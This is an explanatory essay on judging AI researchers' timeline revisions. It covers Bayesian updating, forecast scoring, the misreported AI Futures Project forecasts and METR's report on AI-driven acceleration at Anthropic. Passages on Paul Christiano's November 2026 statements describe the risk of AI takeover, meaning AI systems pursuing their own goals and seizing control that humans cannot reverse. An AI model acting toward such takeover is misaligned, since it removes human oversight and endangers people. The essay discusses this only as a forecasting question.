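# How forecasters should weigh sudden public timeline revisions by prominent AI researchers

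## AI timelines, and what a change of forecast can tell others

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do all the work of a human AI researcher. Officials, investors and research directors plan around these forecasts, which change over time. A revision is a change to a researcher's timeline that the researcher announces publicly. An update is any change that anyone makes to a probability, announced or not. The practical problem is how much one person's revision should lead another person to update. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a milestone by the end of 2028, and a famous researcher who previously predicted a date in the 2030s announces that it will probably come next year. The forecaster has to decide whether to raise the 20% to 25%, raise it to 45%, or leave it unchanged.

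In November 2026, many people had to decide how much weight to give sudden timeline revisions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Six days after the update, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

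### Why a timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows when AI will pass a future milestone, so the best way to state a timeline is to give the probability that it will have done so by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. The resulting distribution is usually lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive before today but may take decades or never come.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues for this form in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His example is an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast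 implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord's own interval is wider still, from about three years to more than a hundred.

People usually reduce all this to a median date, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have arrived. Kokotajlo's was 2030. The median is a reasonable choice if there is room for only one number, but it leaves out the spread. Ord points out that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean between three and five, when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a long interview, Ord lists taking in point estimates without their error bars as one of 14 common mistakes.

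Comparing medians can also make two people look further apart than they are. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded after the November revisions, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil, a long-standing sceptic of short timelines, had a median of 2040 for full automation. But they also compared probabilities for one event, a runaway acceleration before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge.

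A careless reader can see a revision where none took place. Kokotajlo's most likely year and his median differed by two years within a single forecast, so anyone who quotes the first and later the second will report a two-year delay. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers made a similar mistake when they covered the group's new model, comparing its old most likely year with a new median. The group's dates had moved later, but by less than the comparison implied. Other coverage gives no usable number. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told Defense One readers in the headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a probability of 5% or 60%.

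### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The arithmetic of updating is easier in odds than in percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Evidence then acts on the odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains it with a medical test. One patient in five has a disease, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is therefore three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 3:4. A patient who tests positive has about a 43% chance of being sick.

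To weigh a revision, a forecaster needs rough estimates of how likely the researcher would be to make this announcement if the milestone will arrive by the date in question, and how likely if it won't. If those chances are 30% and 10%, their ratio is 3, and a forecaster who began at 20% moves to about 43%. Chances of 60% and 20% would lead to the same update, because only the ratio matters. If a researcher announces shorter timelines every spring regardless of what happened over the winter, the ratio is close to 1, and forecasters should barely change their forecast.

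The size of an update also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 2% to about 6%, and a probability of 50% to 75%. The update magnitude, meaning the absolute change in probability, is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although both forecasters gave the announcement the same weight.

### Scoring forecasts, and why long-range ones escape it

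To judge whether such updates help, a forecaster needs to score them, usually with the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives the natural baseline of 0.25, which is the score for answering 50% to every question.

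In the running example, the forecaster who stays at 20% scores 0.64 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.04 if it does not. Moving to 43% changes those scores to 0.32 and 0.18, an improvement of 0.32 in the first case and a worsening of 0.14 in the second. On average, the move improves the score only if the real chance of the milestone arriving in time is above 31.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Overreacting to a revision therefore reduces accuracy, just as underreacting does.

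A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Good calibration means that, among all the events a forecaster gives about a 30% chance, about 30% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners becomes pope rather than one in ten, but plainly knows more. The Brier score, on which lower is better, correctly favors the informed forecaster, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

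Brier scores can also mislead, because they depend heavily on the questions. Someone who gives the correct base rate every time will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, with no more skill in the second case than in the first. A researcher who said every January for ten years that there was a 5% chance of human-level AI by December would have an excellent score by now, but it would be very little help in deciding whether to believe that researcher in the eleventh year.

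The larger difficulty with timelines is that forecasts are scored too late or not at all. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the track record of past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. They were often too vague to judge, and the information needed to check even a precise forecast could be hard to find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which asked a panel of forecasters to score research questions, reports the same obstacles for AI. The panel gave its highest score to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. It rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be as important but the least feasible to answer.

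Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that experts have no track record of forecasting when general AI will arrive, however well they know the systems, because it has not arrived yet. Even if the milestone in the example arrives on time, that will be only weak evidence for the 43% forecast over the 20% one, because the outcome was only about twice as probable under the first. Onlookers therefore have to judge a revision largely by the evidence and reasoning behind it.

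### Why a researcher's forecast changes

How much weight a revised timeline deserves depends on what caused the revision. It can come from new public evidence, new private evidence, better reasoning about old evidence, a changed definition, or social and professional pressure. Whatever the cause, onlookers usually see only an earlier or later date from a well-known researcher.

Public evidence was the main stated cause of the November revision. Lifland and colleagues named as their biggest single influence a public report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Forecasters who had already read the report and updated on it gained only the group's interpretation from the revision. For others, the revision was mainly a good reason to read the report.

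A revised forecast tells outsiders more when it rests on private evidence, because they have no other way to get at that evidence. An employee of an AI company may have seen unreleased models or internal measurements but be free to publish only a changed opinion. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this is the case. For example, Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. In its history of his forecasts, the AI Futures Project mentions the new job alongside the new date but does not say whether anything he saw there caused the change.

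Researchers sometimes revise a forecast because they have rethought it, not because anything new has happened. In July 2025 Eli Lifland, who is listed first on the November announcement, moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected errors in its own model. Such a correction matters mainly to people who had relied on the old figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that much of November's movement came from this kind of rethinking. He agreed with its direction, but wrote that many of the updates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", based on what the companies had been saying for months. If he is right, a forecaster who had already taken those statements into account had little reason to move when others did.

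A change of definition provides no evidence about when AI will reach a milestone, but it can produce the largest apparent shifts in a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A researcher who switched from one milestone to the other between two interviews would seem to have revised their forecast by 69 years, even if their beliefs had not changed. Few people would switch between milestones that far apart, but smaller changes of definition are easy to make. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that people mean by a timeline, including the time until a system with some capability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

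The remaining explanation is pressure from colleagues, employers, funders or an audience. This is hard to document because people rarely admit to it and may not notice it. Lifland did acknowledge a social influence. His median went from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024, and he later attributed this at least in part to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people could supply arguments as well as pressure, so the change need not have been a mistake. Still, an onlooker who treated it as independent evidence for short timelines would have counted their views twice. Pressure can also lead to later forecasts. In 2021 Lifland had leaned towards later dates because he thought people who work on AI are selected for believing in early ones.

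Real revisions have a mix of these causes, and the researcher may not know how much each one contributed. Lifland also wrote about the 2024 change, "I forget why I updated".

### Two simple policies

A forecaster without time to sort all this out might adopt the researcher's number. The best reason to do so is that someone who works on these systems daily has probably read the public evidence more closely than the forecaster has, may have seen evidence that isn't public, and has already turned it into a date. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reasoned somewhat like this after Christiano's interview. He was already shortening his own timelines, and took the interview as further reason to do so because Christiano's standing and experience meant that his words "carry considerable weight".

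The policy gives conflicting answers when two experts disagree. A forecaster who puts the chances before 2029 at 20% would go above 50% by following Kokotajlo and stay at 20% by following Erdil, though both men had seen the November evidence. Following whoever spoke most recently would make the forecast depend on the order of the interviews.

The opposite policy is to ignore the announcement and look only at the evidence about AI itself. The best argument for it is that opinions are based on evidence, so a forecaster who has already counted the evidence should not count it again because a prominent researcher has reacted to it. Ignoring the announcement also keeps the forecaster from accepting a step in the researcher's argument without examining it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, complained that people were updating too quickly on the METR report, which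 concerned the automation of AI research and left open whether that automation would lead to superintelligence. Someone who copied a new date for superintelligence would have accepted that link without noticing. But the policy ignores whatever the researcher knows privately, and it relies on the forecaster having read and understood the public evidence, which is often not the case.

A forecaster who ignores every announcement gives each one a likelihood ratio of 1. A forecaster who follows the researcher uses whatever ratio is needed to reach the researcher's number. Moving from 20% to 50% takes a ratio of 4, and moving from 20% to 80% takes a ratio of 16. A forecaster who follows therefore treats the more extreme announcement as four times stronger evidence, whatever the researcher's reason for making it.

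## Establishing what the researcher changed

Before asking why a researcher revised a forecast, a forecaster needs to know exactly what changed. The forecaster should check, in order, the milestone, the percentile (whether a date is the median or some other point of the distribution), any condition on the forecast, the earlier statement that the new one replaces, and the date of each statement. Headlines usually omit at least one of these, so the forecaster should start with the transcript or post in which the researcher gave the figure.

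### What the figure refers to

The first thing to establish is which milestone the researcher is forecasting, because a small difference in wording can change a forecast more than years of progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The survey asked most of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked the rest about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence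 within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a similar gap of 69 years between the two wordings. In the seven years between surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved about 14 years earlier, from roughly 2061 to 2047. The wording therefore made about five times as much difference as the time between surveys.

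Even the form of the question affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the researchers found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. So a researcher may seem to have changed their mind because one interviewer asked for a median date and another asked for the probability by 2030.

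Many forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In January 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project gave the dates they expected, all things considered. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which came out that summer, gave dates that assumed development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who directly compares the two sets of dates will mistake the effect of the new assumption for a change of belief.

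### Paul Christiano's statements of November 2026

Christiano gave several figures within about a week, for different events and periods. On 9 November he began the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes what Christiano called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but described it as "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, making the real figure lower.

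In the interview that Patel published on 16 November, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next twelve months at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 1 in 3 if development does not slow. Patel's summary describes that superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. The longer quotations in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Christiano did not use this description in the sentence with the figure, although he spoke elsewhere in the interview of AI that could overthrow the government.

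| When | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures, from 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" |
| Lectures, from 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Interview, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Interview, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, no precautions that slow it much | Significantly above 10% |
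| Interview, 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | No slowing | About 33% |

Only the last row is a timeline for AI capability. The takeover figures also depend on whether people could keep control of a system that capable. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the full-speed risk within a year cannot exceed the 33% chance of superintelligence, so Christiano's "significantly more than 10%" must be between 10% and 33%.

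Christiano's 33% assumes that nobody slows down, so a forecaster has to adjust it before comparing it with an ordinary forecast. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody slows down, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year to 5%. If they fully accepted Christiano's figure, their overall forecast would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 22%. The 60% and the 5% are the forecaster's own estimates, and Christiano's statement includes no information about either.

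Press reports of these statements varied a good deal. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, told Forbes Australia readers about the "high risk" within three years but omitted the roughly 50% estimate and its condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the one-year figure in the headline and the conditions in the text. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) distinguished the two periods and noted that the larger figure was conditional. But it described the condition as AI labs failing to take "proactive steps", which is different from going as fast as possible, since a lab could tighten its security without slowing down. Mowshowitz, who quotes Christiano at length, opens with a 50% chance of disaster at full speed and omits the three-year period.

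According to the subheading of Wells's article, AI "will probably kill most of us". The closest statement he quotes is Christiano's remark that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That means only that AI is more likely to kill them than heart disease or any other single cause, which could be true even if the probability were well under 50%.

Reporters also described Christiano differently. Field twice calls him "formerly of OpenAI", where he led alignment research before heading AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, but in September 2026 he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, so Constantin's "OpenAI board member" is more current. That label could lead readers to mistake his figures for an OpenAI forecast, but Christiano told Patel that he was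 speaking as a private citizen.

### What Christiano had said before

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These all-things-considered figures allowed for the possibility of a slowdown. Loss of control in this sense is close enough to a takeover to compare the two.

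The one-year figures are the most comparable. A move from 4% to 10% in ten weeks multiplies the odds by 2.7, although the second one-year period ends about two months later than the first. But the November wording is loose. Someone who thinks in multiples could describe 4% as more like 10% than 1%, because 10 is two and a half times 4 while 4 is four times 1. Christiano said that the last few weeks had been on his mind, so his estimate probably rose, but 2.7 is only a rough measure of how much.

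Christiano's three-year figures are not directly comparable, because September's 15% allows for a slowdown and November's 50% assumes there won't be one. Comparing them anyway would give a 5.7-fold rise in the odds. He gave no unconditional three-year figure in November. A 10% risk in each year would give a 27% risk over three years, and he said that much of the risk came after the first year. His unconditional figure was therefore probably between 27% and 50%.

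In his September statement, Christiano gave no probability for superintelligence within a year. He wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years, and that he believed superintelligence would follow if automation led to a rapid enough acceleration. He also mentioned OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A hasty reader could mistake that prediction for Christiano's own forecast and wrongly conclude that he revised it in November.

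In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The large gap between those figures and the 1 in 3 chance within a year partly reflects a different question. Patel had asked about AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures the energy of a star. Christiano took this to mean a civilisation with about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would need vast industry as well as clever machines. He reckoned that getting there by 2030 would require AI able to do human jobs within about three or four years, or by about 2027. His 15% therefore implied at least a 15% chance that such AI would exist by about now or next year. That is a weaker milestone than superintelligence, and in 2023 he was also allowing for deliberate slowdowns. His timeline has very likely shortened since then, but the two interviews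 do not show by how much.

A researcher's forecast can also be older than the interview. Christiano told Patel that his figures were six to nine months old and that he hadn't revisited them. Later he guessed that the 40% came from before he had seen GPT-4. He then noticed that the estimates he had just made for the separate steps suggested about 60% by 2040, and said he had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection. Moving from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and he had learned nothing new about AI in between. A change of that size between two interviews could easily be just this kind of imprecision.

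### The misreported forecasts of December 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superintelligent. In December the project released a new forecasting model with an interactive website. Many readers concluded that Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, had moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2034, but neither date was his median.

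The 2027 date came from the scenario. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the authors had tried to write down what they thought was most likely, though whether that meant the median or the mode was debatable, and that any specific detail was unlikely to come true. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

There was also confusion about whose forecast the later date was. The website opened with results based on Lifland's assumptions, and Lifland expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had implied that these default results were Kokotajlo's view. The site said whose assumptions it was using, but the group switched the default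 to Kokotajlo's to prevent further misunderstanding.

The default results were also not a median forecast, even for Lifland. The AI Futures Project says they show the model's output when every input is set to its median, which sometimes differs significantly from the median of many simulated runs. Its members then adjust the model's results for whatever they think it leaves out. In January, Lifland's own median for AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks was a year and a half earlier than his model's.

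Some headlines changed the milestone as well. The Guardian's was about a delay to the "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc reported that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. The authors replied that they had never been confident that even AGI would arrive that year.

The proper comparison is between each man's old and new medians for the same milestone. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its own records, the delays are about two and a half and three and a half years, compared with the seven years reported in the story.

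The story kept circulating after the clarification. On 12 October 2026, after the group had shortened its forecasts again, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. The headline gives 2034 as the date for AGI, but the article later gives it as the date for superintelligence. It also quotes Kokotajlo as acknowledging that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, words that match a November 2025 post in which he gave his own date as around 2030. A reader who found this article in October would have taken an old and exaggerated delay for a new one, when the actual forecasts were getting shorter.

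Friendlier sources made smaller mistakes of the same kind. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, says his median was 2027 at the time of publication and later moved to 2029. His own record puts the median at publication at 2028, which makes the delay one year instead of two.

### Turning a median into a probability

Once a forecaster has two comparable medians, the next step is to convert them into probabilities for the date that matters. A median alone does not fix these, so the conversion needs an assumption about the rest of the distribution. The simplest is that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it is still to come then halves with each median period that passes. If the median is m years away, the probability of arrival within t years is:

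probability = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With a median of 8 years, the chance of arrival within three years is 1 − 2^(−3/8), or 23%. With a median of 3 years, it is 50%. A researcher whose median moves from 8 years to 3 has therefore raised the probability by 27 percentage points and multiplied the odds by 3.4.

| Median | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 50% | 90% |
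| 5 years | 13% | 34% | 75% |
| 8 years | 8% | 23% | 58% |
| 15 years | 5% | 13% | 37% |

The same revision changes the odds of arrival by different amounts for different dates. Moving the median from 8 years away to 3 multiplies the odds of arrival within one year by 2.9, and within ten years by 6.6. A forecaster should calculate the change for the date in their own question.

Forecasters can check the constant-chance assumption when a researcher has published more than a median. It fits the 2016 survey fairly well. From the two medians that Grace and colleagues report, it gives a 13% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and an 11% chance of full automation within 20, while the surveyed researchers gave 10% for each. It fits Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 less well. From his median of about five years, it gives a 34% chance of arrival within three years and a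 3% chance that it takes more than 25, while he gave about 28% and 10%.

If the researcher has stated a probability for the relevant date, the forecaster should use that instead of converting a median. Erdil's 2040 median for full automation converts to about a 10% chance before 2029. In his debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he gave expert-beating AI a 20% chance by then. The milestones differ, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but a forecaster who used the conversion for a question about expert-beating AI would have arrived at half of Erdil's stated probability.

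The formula also shows how a forecast can shorten without its date changing. Suppose a researcher gives a median of 2032 in 2024 and again in 2029. The median was 8 years away and is now 3. If the yearly chance had stayed the same, five years without the milestone would have moved the median to 2037. By repeating 2032, the researcher has raised the odds of arrival within the next three years 3.4-fold, as in the calculation above, probably without making news. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half.

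Whether a repeated date reflects a change of view depends on why the researcher chose it. A researcher who expects the milestone in 2032 because a particular computing project will finish then can repeat that date every year without changing their view. When researchers don't say why they chose a date, forecasters would do well to work out the time remaining at each statement before deciding which way the forecast has moved.

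The conversion shows how much the story of the seven-year delay overstated Kokotajlo's revision. If his median had moved from 2027 in April 2025 to 2034 in January 2026, his probability of AGI within three years would have fallen from about 60% to 22%, a more than fivefold drop in the odds. His actual medians imply a fall from about 47% to 35%, which divides the odds by 1.7.

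## Finding out what a revision rests on

Once a forecaster knows what a researcher has changed, the next step is to trace the change to its evidence. The AI Futures Project's revision of 10 November 2026 is a good example because the group published its reasoning and other people soon examined it. The main influence on the revision was METR's report on Anthropic, which rests on data that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. METR based its estimates on that data, and the AI Futures Project used the estimates in forecasting a date for automated AI research. Outsiders can check only some of these steps.

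### METR's report on Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the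 Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

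The interval comes from METR's main analysis, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were understated, part of the 1.9 is presumably an artefact. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

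METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the unredacted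 report. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure, at least roughly, but have to take the 80% figure on trust.

Several people examined the 1.9 figure. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in different ways and thought the points fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That is still an acceleration, though a smaller one.

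Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, disputed the cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the ordinary public index, the best models across the industry began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. So Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain from training models to reason, a year or so after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because the assistants weren't good enough in 2024. If this explanation is right, the 1.9 is real but gives little reason to expect the pace to keep rising. METR may have seen evidence that rules it out, but the public scores are compatible with both accounts.

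### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues first used METR's estimates to isolate AI's contribution. They calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. A rough check gives about the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. The 1.7 speedup put the real world five months ahead of the group's AI 2027 scenario.

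They then estimated when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several simple methods and one elaborate one. SAR arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's judgement about research continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
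| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff say they get from AI grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point gained on the ECI brings a growing increase in speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to keep AI progress accelerating | During 2027 |
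| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The first four methods are cautious in one respect, because they leave out the further speed-up that would come from AI doing more of the research. But most of them start from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than the number of rows suggests. The paper also warned that staff may overestimate the speed-ups they report, though the method that extends those reports directly gives the latest date in the table.

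The filtered model uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with its own settings for quantities that nobody knows exactly. It leaves that model unchanged but discards every simulated future that does not match the acceleration derived from METR's report. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027, earlier than the research-taste estimate. This was partly because AIs in these futures typically already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because most of the remaining futures had been growing faster than that.

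Their final forecasts were judgements informed by all these results. Each thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

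### When a forecaster's own model is surprised

Forecasters call a model "surprised" when something happens that it had given a low probability. Less than three months earlier, the group had made forecasts with the same model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which contained those forecasts, said that improvements to the group's modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

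A surprise like this is evidence against the model, although the model could still be sound and the outcome just unlikely. Filtering the simulations assumes that the model is sound. Suppose a forecaster had given the model an 80% chance of being right and the other 20% to a rough alternative under which a 1.7-fold acceleration had a 30% chance. Once the acceleration is known to be real, the model's chance of being right should fall from 80% to about 35%. The simulations that survive the filter would then be unlikely outcomes of a model that is itself more likely wrong than right.

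The paper acknowledges this problem and looks to the model's settings and structure for explanations of why it was wrong, but calls the analysis highly preliminary and reaches no strong conclusions. The straight-line methods are useful here because they rely less on the model, although the research-taste method is a simplified version of it.

The forecaster could also conclude that the measurement was wrong. Someone who fully trusted the model would have begun with at most a 4% chance that the true acceleration was 1.7 or more. Suppose METR would produce estimates like these 60% of the time if the acceleration was that high, and 10% of the time if it was lower. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises 4% to 20%, so that person should still have thought it 80% likely that the acceleration was below 1.7. The filtered model treats 1.7 as a fact, which gives METR's estimate priority over the August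 forecast. This is defensible, since METR had looked inside the company and the forecast was partly guesswork, but an onlooker may weigh the two differently.

A surprise also depends on what the forecaster expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models how AI speeds up AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Someone who had expected 1.6 had much less to correct, and would overcorrect if they shortened their timeline by as many months as the AI Futures Project did.

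### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings. By 22 November he had become uneasy with it, and he gave five reasons for not expecting superintelligence in 2027. Some concern METR's estimates and others what forecasters inferred from them.

The most technical objection is about experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to the power that goes into training a finished model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but did not rule out experimental compute. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic had almost certainly increased it faster than usual, because researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a follow-up six days later, he used a formula from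 Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

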